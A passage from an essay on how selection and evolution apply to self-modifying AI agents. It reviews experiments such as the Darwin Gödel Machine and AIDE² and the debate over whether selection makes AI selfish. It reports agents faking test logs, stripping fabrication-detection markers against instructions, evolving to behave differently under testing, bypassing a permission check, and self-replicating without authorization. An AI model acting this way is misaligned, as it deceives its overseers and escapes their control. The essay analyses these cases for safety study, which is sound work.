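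The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Because finding such proofs is impractical, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

Their experiments start with a single coding agent, an AI model that can run commands and edit files. The model stays frozen, so agents can change only the scaffold around it. Each of the 80 rounds produces one new agent:

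1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive permanently.

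The experimenters used two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
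| The first agent writes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| The newest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

The last version has no archive, and it barely improved on the first agent. It resembles the chain in Harris's model where each program has only one successor, so a bad change harms every later program. The archive has much the same effect as the preservation condition, but doesn't use resources on exact copies. It keeps a good agent available as a parent even if all its children are bad. Many children were bad. Only 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, and only 32.5% in each of the last two versions.

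The archive also lets the search continue through temporary drops in score, like those caused by the harmful mutations that led to EQU in Avida. In the line that produced the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A search that always breeds from the highest scorer would probably have abandoned that line.

These comparisons rest on few runs because one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks, so the difference between 38% and 30% is four tasks. Luck also tends to raise the score of whichever agent scores highest. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved only 30.7%, while the first agent did as well as before. The 27-point gap on SWE-bench between the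 full system and the one without an archive is much harder to explain by chance.

The evidence on whether the improvements carry over to other models is also mixed. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, but the scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

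Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that writes better code is also better at improving itself. This may be wrong, because a program's fitness may differ greatly from its lineage exponent. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's own score predicts the success of its descendants.

They compared this score with a clade score. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, and its score is the share of tasks solved across all its members' attempts. Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks and its three descendants solve two each. Agent B solves only four, but its descendants solve six, seven and seven. A's clade score is 12/40 = 30%, and B's is 24/40 = 60%. B therefore looks like the better parent, even though A solves more tasks itself.

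After each search, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated its correlation with the two predictors. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the branch with the best descendant from the clade score.

| Predictor | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
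| Own score, in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Clade score, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

(The main figures give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more tests. The figures in brackets weight all agents equally.)

A correlation between 0.27 and 0.44 means an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' success. The clade score did better in every comparison, though only slightly on SWE-bench when all agents counted equally. The three rows come from three different searches, so part of the difference may be due to the agents each search produced.

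The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by clade score. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution based on how many tests the agent's clade has passed and failed, and it breeds from the agent with the highest number. Clades with few tests have wide distributions, so their agents can still be chosen. The system also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, which avoids wasting tests on agents that fail from the start.

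All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine had found an agent that solved 56.7%, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks, but the difference in computing time was larger. It used 517 processor-hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of that saving comes from running modifications and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

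In a longer search with 8,000 tests, the score on the full SWE-bench set of 500 tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, so most of the gain was not specific to the tasks used for selection.

However, a clade score measures only past performance, so a line that has done well so far may still die out, as program 110's line does in Harris's binary tree.

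### When the evaluator changes too

Searches with a fixed test eventually stall. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *who evaluates the evaluator* that once a population is strong enough, all candidates score about the same, so the score no longer helps to choose between them. Fisher's theorem implies the same, since selection cannot raise mean fitness if fitness does not vary.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improves its evaluator during the search. The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, the same AI evaluator scores all the agents while the search breeds rival evaluators. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. If a rival does better, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system erases every score the old one gave.

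Erasing the scores is necessary because a 70% from a lenient evaluator may mean less than a 50% from a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, changing the evaluator hardly affected the ranking of the agents.

As a result, fitness has no fixed scale. An exact copy of an agent can receive a different score in the next epoch, so it is not a locked copy in Harris's sense. For the same reason, f* is well defined only within an epoch. Iacob and colleagues therefore select an overall winner only where they have fixed tests or known answers. For tasks such as writing scientific papers, they select a separate winner in each epoch.

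The evaluators are always compared on the same examples. If each evaluator's measured accuracy on these examples is within one percentage point of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most two points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

In the newest experiment, the agents use GPT-6 Astra and solve long programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. An AI code reviewer scores their work in addition to the benchmark's own tests. Both searches ran the agents at low reasoning effort, and the researchers then also tested the best agents at higher effort:

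| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra with a standard scaffold | Best agent, fixed evaluation | Best agent, evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% on SWE-bench is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra scores higher on a newer and harder benchmark without an evolved scaffold. Evolving the scaffold still helps, but the gain shrinks from 13 points at low effort to less than three at high effort. With fixed evaluation, there is no gain at high effort.

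The search with fixed evaluation also stopped finding better agents, while the one with an evolving reviewer kept improving. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes instead that such plateaus occur because an agent runs out of changes it can reach. It also points out that human programmers' progress leveled off in much the same way before they had AI tools, so a plateau alone cannot confirm this explanation. On DeepSWE, the two searches used the same frozen model, which suggests that evaluation was at least part of the problem there.

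The results for paper writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers by the best writer found with a fixed evaluator. With about the same amount of search, the evolving system found a writer whose papers the panel accepted 38.8% of the time. But one of the reviewers came from that system, and no humans reviewed the papers, so the papers may have become better or only better suited to AI reviewers. One of the older reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted.

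On mathematical proofs, the evolving system's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the evolving system's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

### Which parts of AIDE² stayed fixed

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of a research agent. Each new version works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. If it gets a better grade than the best version so far, it becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

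Over eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals. Seven were accepted, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The accepted changes included a new way of choosing which ideas to pursue and much shorter prompts. In two further runs, two and four proposals were accepted.

The outer agent, the rule for accepting proposals, the tasks and the AI models all stayed fixed.

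Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved research agent would also make a better outer agent. They used the best version from the first 50 steps as the outer agent in three new runs and the original outer agent in three others. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the original. There were too few runs to be conclusive, but the results give no sign that self-improvement was about to accelerate.

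A system called HyperAgents, in which the part that rewrites the agents can also be rewritten, provides some evidence that the improvement process itself can improve. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers moved an evolved improver to a new task, grading mathematics, and stopped it from changing further. It raised the score by 0.630, while the original improver did not raise it at all.

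When grades are noisy, always keeping the agent with the highest grade can let a lucky agent stay on top and become the basis for all later agents. If 100 equally good agents had grades that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best grade would be about 0.075 above the average, which is as large as the whole gain in AIDE². Chance is unlikely to explain that gain, because the final agent also beat the first one on four benchmarks that weren't used for selection. But some useless changes were accepted. One accepted rewrite contained a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but on those four benchmarks the rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

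### Higher scores without better work

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, many of which are cases of reward hacking.

Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to learn to walk and scored them by their average speed. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. In another experiment, programs scored well if their output matched the correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and a flaw in the test then gave every program a perfect score. This removed the fitness differences that selection acts on.

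Programs can also evolve to behave differently when they are being tested. Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant separately and removing it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the tests always used the same inputs and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the inputs random, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some passed by luck. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that became faster than its ancestors.

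Self-modifying agents have produced similar results. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one agent wrote a fake log saying its code had passed tests that had never run. The log became part of the agent's input, so in later steps the agent treated the code as tested.

The researchers then had the system optimize a score for avoiding such fabrications. Many of the new agents fixed the problem. Others removed the markers that the researchers used to detect fabrications, although their instructions forbade this, and one of these agents got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

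Selection for high scores does not always make this kind of behavior more common. Srikanth and colleagues had their research agents speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains remained when the code ran inside a complete program. The first agent failed this check in 21 of 38 cases and the final agent in 12. This may be because AIDE² graded agents on data they never saw, which made it harder to benefit from tricks that work only on visible tests. Failing the check doesn't prove that an agent exploited the test, since a legitimate improvement may not carry over either.

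In one accepted change, the research agent repaired a grading script that crashed whenever a single test failed. The repair was useful, but it also showed that the agent could change how its own work was graded.

### Few agents and few generations

These experiments test how good a program a search can find, not what a population under selection ends up consisting of. An agent in an archive uses no computing time until the system picks it, so bad agents can stay there forever without displacing good ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine also makes takeovers less likely, because every working child lowers its parent's chance of being chosen again. An exact copy of a parent would start with no children, so it would have higher fitness than the original and would not meet the definition of a locked copy.

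These experiments also involve few agents and few successive rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine created 80 agents per run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for adding agents allows only about 55 after 800 tests. The final agent in AIDE² is seven accepted rewrites from the first. By comparison, the type with a 10% advantage in the earlier example needed 48 generations just to grow from half of the population to 99%.

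Lo and Zhao describe how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They report that the agents proved that solutions can break down in finite time under smooth external forcing. The agents explored different approaches and built on the most promising results, which Lo and Zhao compare to evolution. But the agents also shared their findings, so their work does not form a tree in which each program has a single parent, and they produced a proof rather than a new generation of agents.

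People chose the benchmarks in all the experiments with self-modifying agents, and a different choice might have produced a different winner. On the four benchmarks that were not used to select the AIDE² agents, the final agent beat an earlier version on two and lost to it on the other two. The experimenters also controlled which agents could reproduce, so the results are weak evidence about programs that could obtain computing resources in other ways.

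## Whether AI systems in use meet the conditions

In the experiments so far, the experimenters fixed the test, recorded the family tree and controlled reproduction. AI systems in everyday use have no single test, their family trees are tangled, and several groups of people influence which systems spread. Some of the theory's assumptions roughly hold for these systems, and others clearly fail.

### How much of its successor a model designs

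In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich note that people decided which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself. Harris, by contrast, assumes that a program's own code determines which successors it writes.

AI systems have taken on more of the work since that paper came out in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

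The figure means that a model now has much more influence on what comes next than at the start of the year, though staff, budgets and data still matter a great deal. It doesn't mean that Claude designs a quarter of its successors. In Harris's proofs, the staff could count as part of the chance process that turns one model into the next, but not if they react to how competing models are doing, which they obviously do.

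A model can pass on traits without writing its whole successor. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and a model that later trains on this agent's work may pick up the shortcut too. Many current systems can store changes in this way, even if they cannot alter the procedure that generates and accepts them. Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can pass on a trait through the data it generates even when the trait is not visible in the data.

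A new model may therefore have many parents, whereas every program in Harris's tree has one. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lines of descent. The theorems about extinction then no longer apply, as the earlier case of shared code showed. But selection can work well even when descent doesn't form a tree. Bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out, and AI systems might acquire useful code similarly.

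New variants of AI models mostly come from deliberate redesign, often in large steps, and rarely from copying errors. The error threshold and survival of the flattest therefore barely apply to them.

### Models that copy themselves

Models have copied themselves in tests. They did so without explicit prompting in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and without authorization in *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026). Müller and colleagues, who cite both papers, write that this self-replication is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI is near, but describes the threat as less novel than it seems.

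A successful test shows that a system can copy itself. For a line to grow outside the test, each copy must make more than one further copy on average before someone deletes it or it runs out of computing resources. That average depends as much on the defenders as on the model. Over 50 generations, a line of 1,000 shrinks to about five if each copy makes 0.9 further copies on average, and grows to more than 100,000 if each makes 1.1.

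Evolution also needs variation. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection, because they spread without producing new variants. An AI agent that can rewrite its own prompts or code could produce them.

### Old versions in storage and in use

Like locked copies, AI models on sale stay the same. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeps the same underlying model for its lifetime. Every running instance uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), however many customers it serves.

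But that lifetime ends when the company retires the model. The company may keep the weights, but a file on a disk receives no computing time, so its fitness is zero. Like the stored best string in Rudolph's algorithm, it has no effect on the mean fitness of the running programs, though people can return to it if later versions turn out badly.

Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded, even if it stops supporting the model.

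| Status of the model | Is there an exact copy? | Does it run? | Who can run it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | Yes | Yes, while the company offers it | The company |
| Retired, weights kept | Yes | No | The company |
| Retired, weights deleted | No | No | Nobody |
| Open-weight | Yes, often in many places | Wherever someone chooses to run it | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware |

Even open-weight models do not fully meet the locking condition. The condition applies to every program, and a company has little reason to reserve computers for copies of every experimental version it produces. Harris's convergence theorem therefore does not apply to the current market. People can restore an earlier version, which gives some protection against a lasting decline, but only if they notice the decline and act.

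### Competitors and the ceiling on fitness

A locked copy must also keep its fitness when better programs appear, and commercial models do not. Some competition is compatible with the theory, however. If a new model takes 10% of each older model's computing resources, the ratios between the older models stay the same, and population shares depend only on ratios.

Competition usually changes the ratios too. Suppose 60% of customers use a powerful model A, and 40% use a cheaper model B. Then a company releases C, which is better than A and costs the same. All of A's customers switch to C, while B's customers stay. A had 1.5 times as many customers as B, and now it has none, although neither A nor B has changed. This is frequency-dependent fitness, and it undermines both the preservation floor and the convergence theorem.

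It is harder to say whether fitness is bounded. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. But AIDE² and similar agents could change only some of their parts, and a company can train a new model when the old one stops improving. So a plateau in one loop does not establish the highest fitness that later programs might reach.

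The usual measurements don't settle the question either. A percentage score on a benchmark can't exceed 100%, whatever the models can do. Demand for a model has no such limit, but it isn't the fixed scale that the theory needs, because an unchanged model loses customers when competitors improve.

For the next few years, the ceiling may matter less than how models are replaced. In the earlier example, the rare type with a 10% advantage needed 145 generations to reach half of the population, but a company can move all its customers to a new model in a day. The company's population then concentrates on one program because the company chose it, not because it slowly outgrew another. If the choice is a mistake, the whole population becomes worse at once.

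### Who sets fitness

Open Forum considers that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. People can copy models, the models differ, and people reuse, refine or deploy some of them more than others. Boudry and Friederich accept that many forms of market competition satisfy Lewontin's conditions. The disagreement is mainly about who selects and what they select for.

Developers choose which models to release, but others also influence selection. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that a company may select for docility while platforms select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers select for offensive capability. Boudry replies that this is breeding with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different preferences made it less likely that all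 dogs would become alike.

In a recent experiment with AI systems, simple payment rules determined what spread. Pilgrim and colleagues started each run with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

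Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. In a third condition, there were no payments, and the system replaced two random agents in each round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

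| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

(The figures are averages over ten runs.)

An agent broke even by answering 80% of the questions correctly in one market, and by using 100 tokens per answer in the other, which charged for tokens. In the second market, prompts evolved that told the agent not to show any reasoning, including one that read "Silence is mandatory". Agents with these prompts used few tokens and got nearly every answer wrong.

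Accuracy fell because of a correlation within the model, which does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. A charge for one trait therefore also changed accuracy, which had no price. An agent's scheming could not have caused the loss, because nobody had told the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts what the payment rules were, and the agents received no feedback.

This was domestication by the usual definition, since the experimenters set the rules and controlled reproduction. This control therefore does not guarantee a useful result. However, the market was unrealistic in an important way, because no customer ever left over a wrong answer. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do less well where people check the work, but in many fields people can't check it or don't bother.

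### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that economic and national competition will push companies and governments to use the most effective agents they can get. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Hendrycks predicts that "those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". The reason, according to slides by Hendrycks (2024), is that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking help information to propagate. In this view, natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable.

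Boudry and Friederich object that the argument uses two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but the expectation of selfishness comes only from evolution in the wild. People who bred dogs for obedience often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, and the resulting dogs were the opposite of selfish. If developers, customers and regulators all prefer cooperative AI systems, competition between companies may make the systems more cooperative. Aviation became safer under competition because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it.

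They think domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could breed them to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also partly agree with Hendrycks, and would expect selfish and dominant systems to emerge if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations.

Müller and colleagues think that people could lose control of AI systems even while still breeding them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) gives their reasoning that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect human control over breeding, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help those systems deceive people and escape control. Boudry points out in reply that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. However, skill at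 chess gives a program no influence over its operators, whereas the abilities to write code and persuade people might. The chess example does support the narrower point that greater ability need not bring a desire to escape.

Their other scenario is an open ecosystem in which nobody controls reproduction. They argue that the danger there comes from attempts at control, because imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that let programs escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

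Deletion by defenders favors programs that evade it, but the population may die out before those programs become common. Suppose a million rogue programs each leave five copies per generation, and one program in a thousand is initially of an evasive type. Defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the evasive ones.

| Generation | Ordinary programs | Evasive programs | Evasive share |
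|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 49,950 | 500 | 1% |
| 2 | 2,498 | 250 | 9% |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 63 | 91% |

Selection for evasion is extremely strong, yet the evasive programs halve in number each generation and will probably be gone after about ten more. Control fails if a variant appears that leaves more than one surviving copy on average. If defenders caught only 70% of a variant's copies, each program would leave 1.5 surviving copies on average, and the variant would spread. Imperfect control can therefore be enough, but it has to work before a large population has had time to produce such a variant.

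Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller and colleagues want complete central human control over AI reproduction. Despite this difference, Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, while a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This fits poorly with Boudry's earlier remark that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and select against deception in later releases. If detected deception reduces a model's chance of having successors, undetected deception can matter too, because the model avoids that penalty. The earlier model of deception as part of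 fitness covers this case. Boudry's point that deceptive text alone does not show that deception has evolved is more convincing.

### Would capable systems stop their own evolution?

Boudry and Friederich suspect that natural selection will become less important as AI systems become more intelligent. A system far more capable than people could redesign itself deliberately, so they see no reason for it to rely on blind trial and error. Others go further and argue that such a system would prevent its own evolution, because a descendant with different goals might work against it, and near-perfect copying takes few resources.

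Error correction can make copying a program almost error-free. Suppose a program takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and copying flips one bit in a trillion. The average copy has eight errors, and only about 0.03% of copies are perfect. If the system instead makes three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, an error survives only if at least two copies are wrong in the same place, and about one result in 40 billion contains an error. More efficient error-correcting codes give similar protection with much less storage.

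Near-perfect copying largely removes the errors in Eigen's model, but selection continues between lines that already differ, as in Fisher's theorem. Evolution then ends only if there is a single line or the existing lines stop competing. A system that locks its entire code also cannot improve. To avoid that, it would have to keep its goals fixed while redesigning everything else, and nobody has shown that goals and abilities can be separated so cleanly.

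Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, argues that even a single AI system would evolve if it were fully autonomous, meaning that it could maintain itself without people.

1. Hardware wears out, so the system must keep producing new parts.
2. The parts differ slightly, and the code keeps changing as the system learns from its surroundings.
3. Some variants happen to have effects that help to maintain or copy them, and these become more common. The system is therefore a population, even if it looks like one agent.
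4. A controller can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored original, but there is no original for something the system has just learned. The controller also can't predict every effect of the new code on the world.
5. Selection gradually favors the conditions that the hardware needs, and people cannot survive in most of these.

The fourth step is a good objection to the argument from near-perfect copying, because a system that learns is no longer an exact copy, however well it protects its bits from errors.

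The third step needs more support. Ellen argues that ruling out evolution requires assuming that none of an enormous number of variants ever has an advantage. But an advantage must also be heritable and large enough to matter. A flaw in one chip is not passed on unless it affects how the system builds other chips. A variant that starts at one in a million with an advantage of 0.0001% per generation needs about 14 million generations to reach half of the population. That would take about 70 million years for hardware that lasts five years, and about 1,600 years for code that copies itself every hour. A controller also doesn't have to foresee every effect, as long as it removes harmful variants faster than they spread.

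Ellen expects such a system to cause human extinction within a few hundred years at most, but has not calculated the rate of evolution. Without a rate, the argument shows that selection inside a learning system is possible, but does not show that the selection would overcome the system's efforts to control it.

### What would show selection in deployed systems

The dominance of one family of AI systems, or the spread of a trait, is not enough to show selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' condition without selection, chance alone left an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lines, with the largest making up 32% of the final population. Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it may mean that the model that rewrote the prompts tended to add instructions to reason carefully.

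In the Price equation, a change that comes from rewriting the prompts belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. By comparing each market with the condition without selection, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute to selection the higher accuracy in the accuracy market and the lower accuracy and lower token use in the other market. The accuracy market also used more tokens, but the difference from the condition without selection was too small to attribute to selection.

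As further evidence, the largest founding line in the market that charged for tokens made up 93% of the final population on average, and in eight of ten runs every agent descended from the same founder. Without selection, the agents in a run never all descended from one founder.

To do the same for deployed systems, researchers would need to know which systems each new one came from, how strongly each has the trait, and how many running descendants it leaves. They would also need to estimate how the trait would change without selection. Companies know how many instances of their models they run, but outsiders generally don't. Public download counts for open-weight models are a poor substitute, because a downloaded model may never run or may run on thousands of machines.

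Gong and colleagues also warn that when several descendants of a model share a fault, they may have inherited it or learned it separately from the same data. To tell the difference, researchers must trace where each system's code and data came from and test the descendants independently. For deception, Boudry would want evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the tendency to their offspring.

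Nobody in this debate has reported such measurements for deployed systems. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the existing arguments as largely abstract, and their own evidence comes from a simulation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that regulators also lack a reproducible way to decide when a deployment is evolvable enough to need special controls. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks.

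Deliberate redesign makes the measurement especially difficult. Suppose a company starts charging by the token, and a year later the average agent writes half as much. This is selection if users dropped the wordy agents and copied the brief ones. But the average could fall just as far because every user told their agent to be brief, without any agent gaining or losing descendants. Only records of individual agents and their descendants could distinguish these cases.
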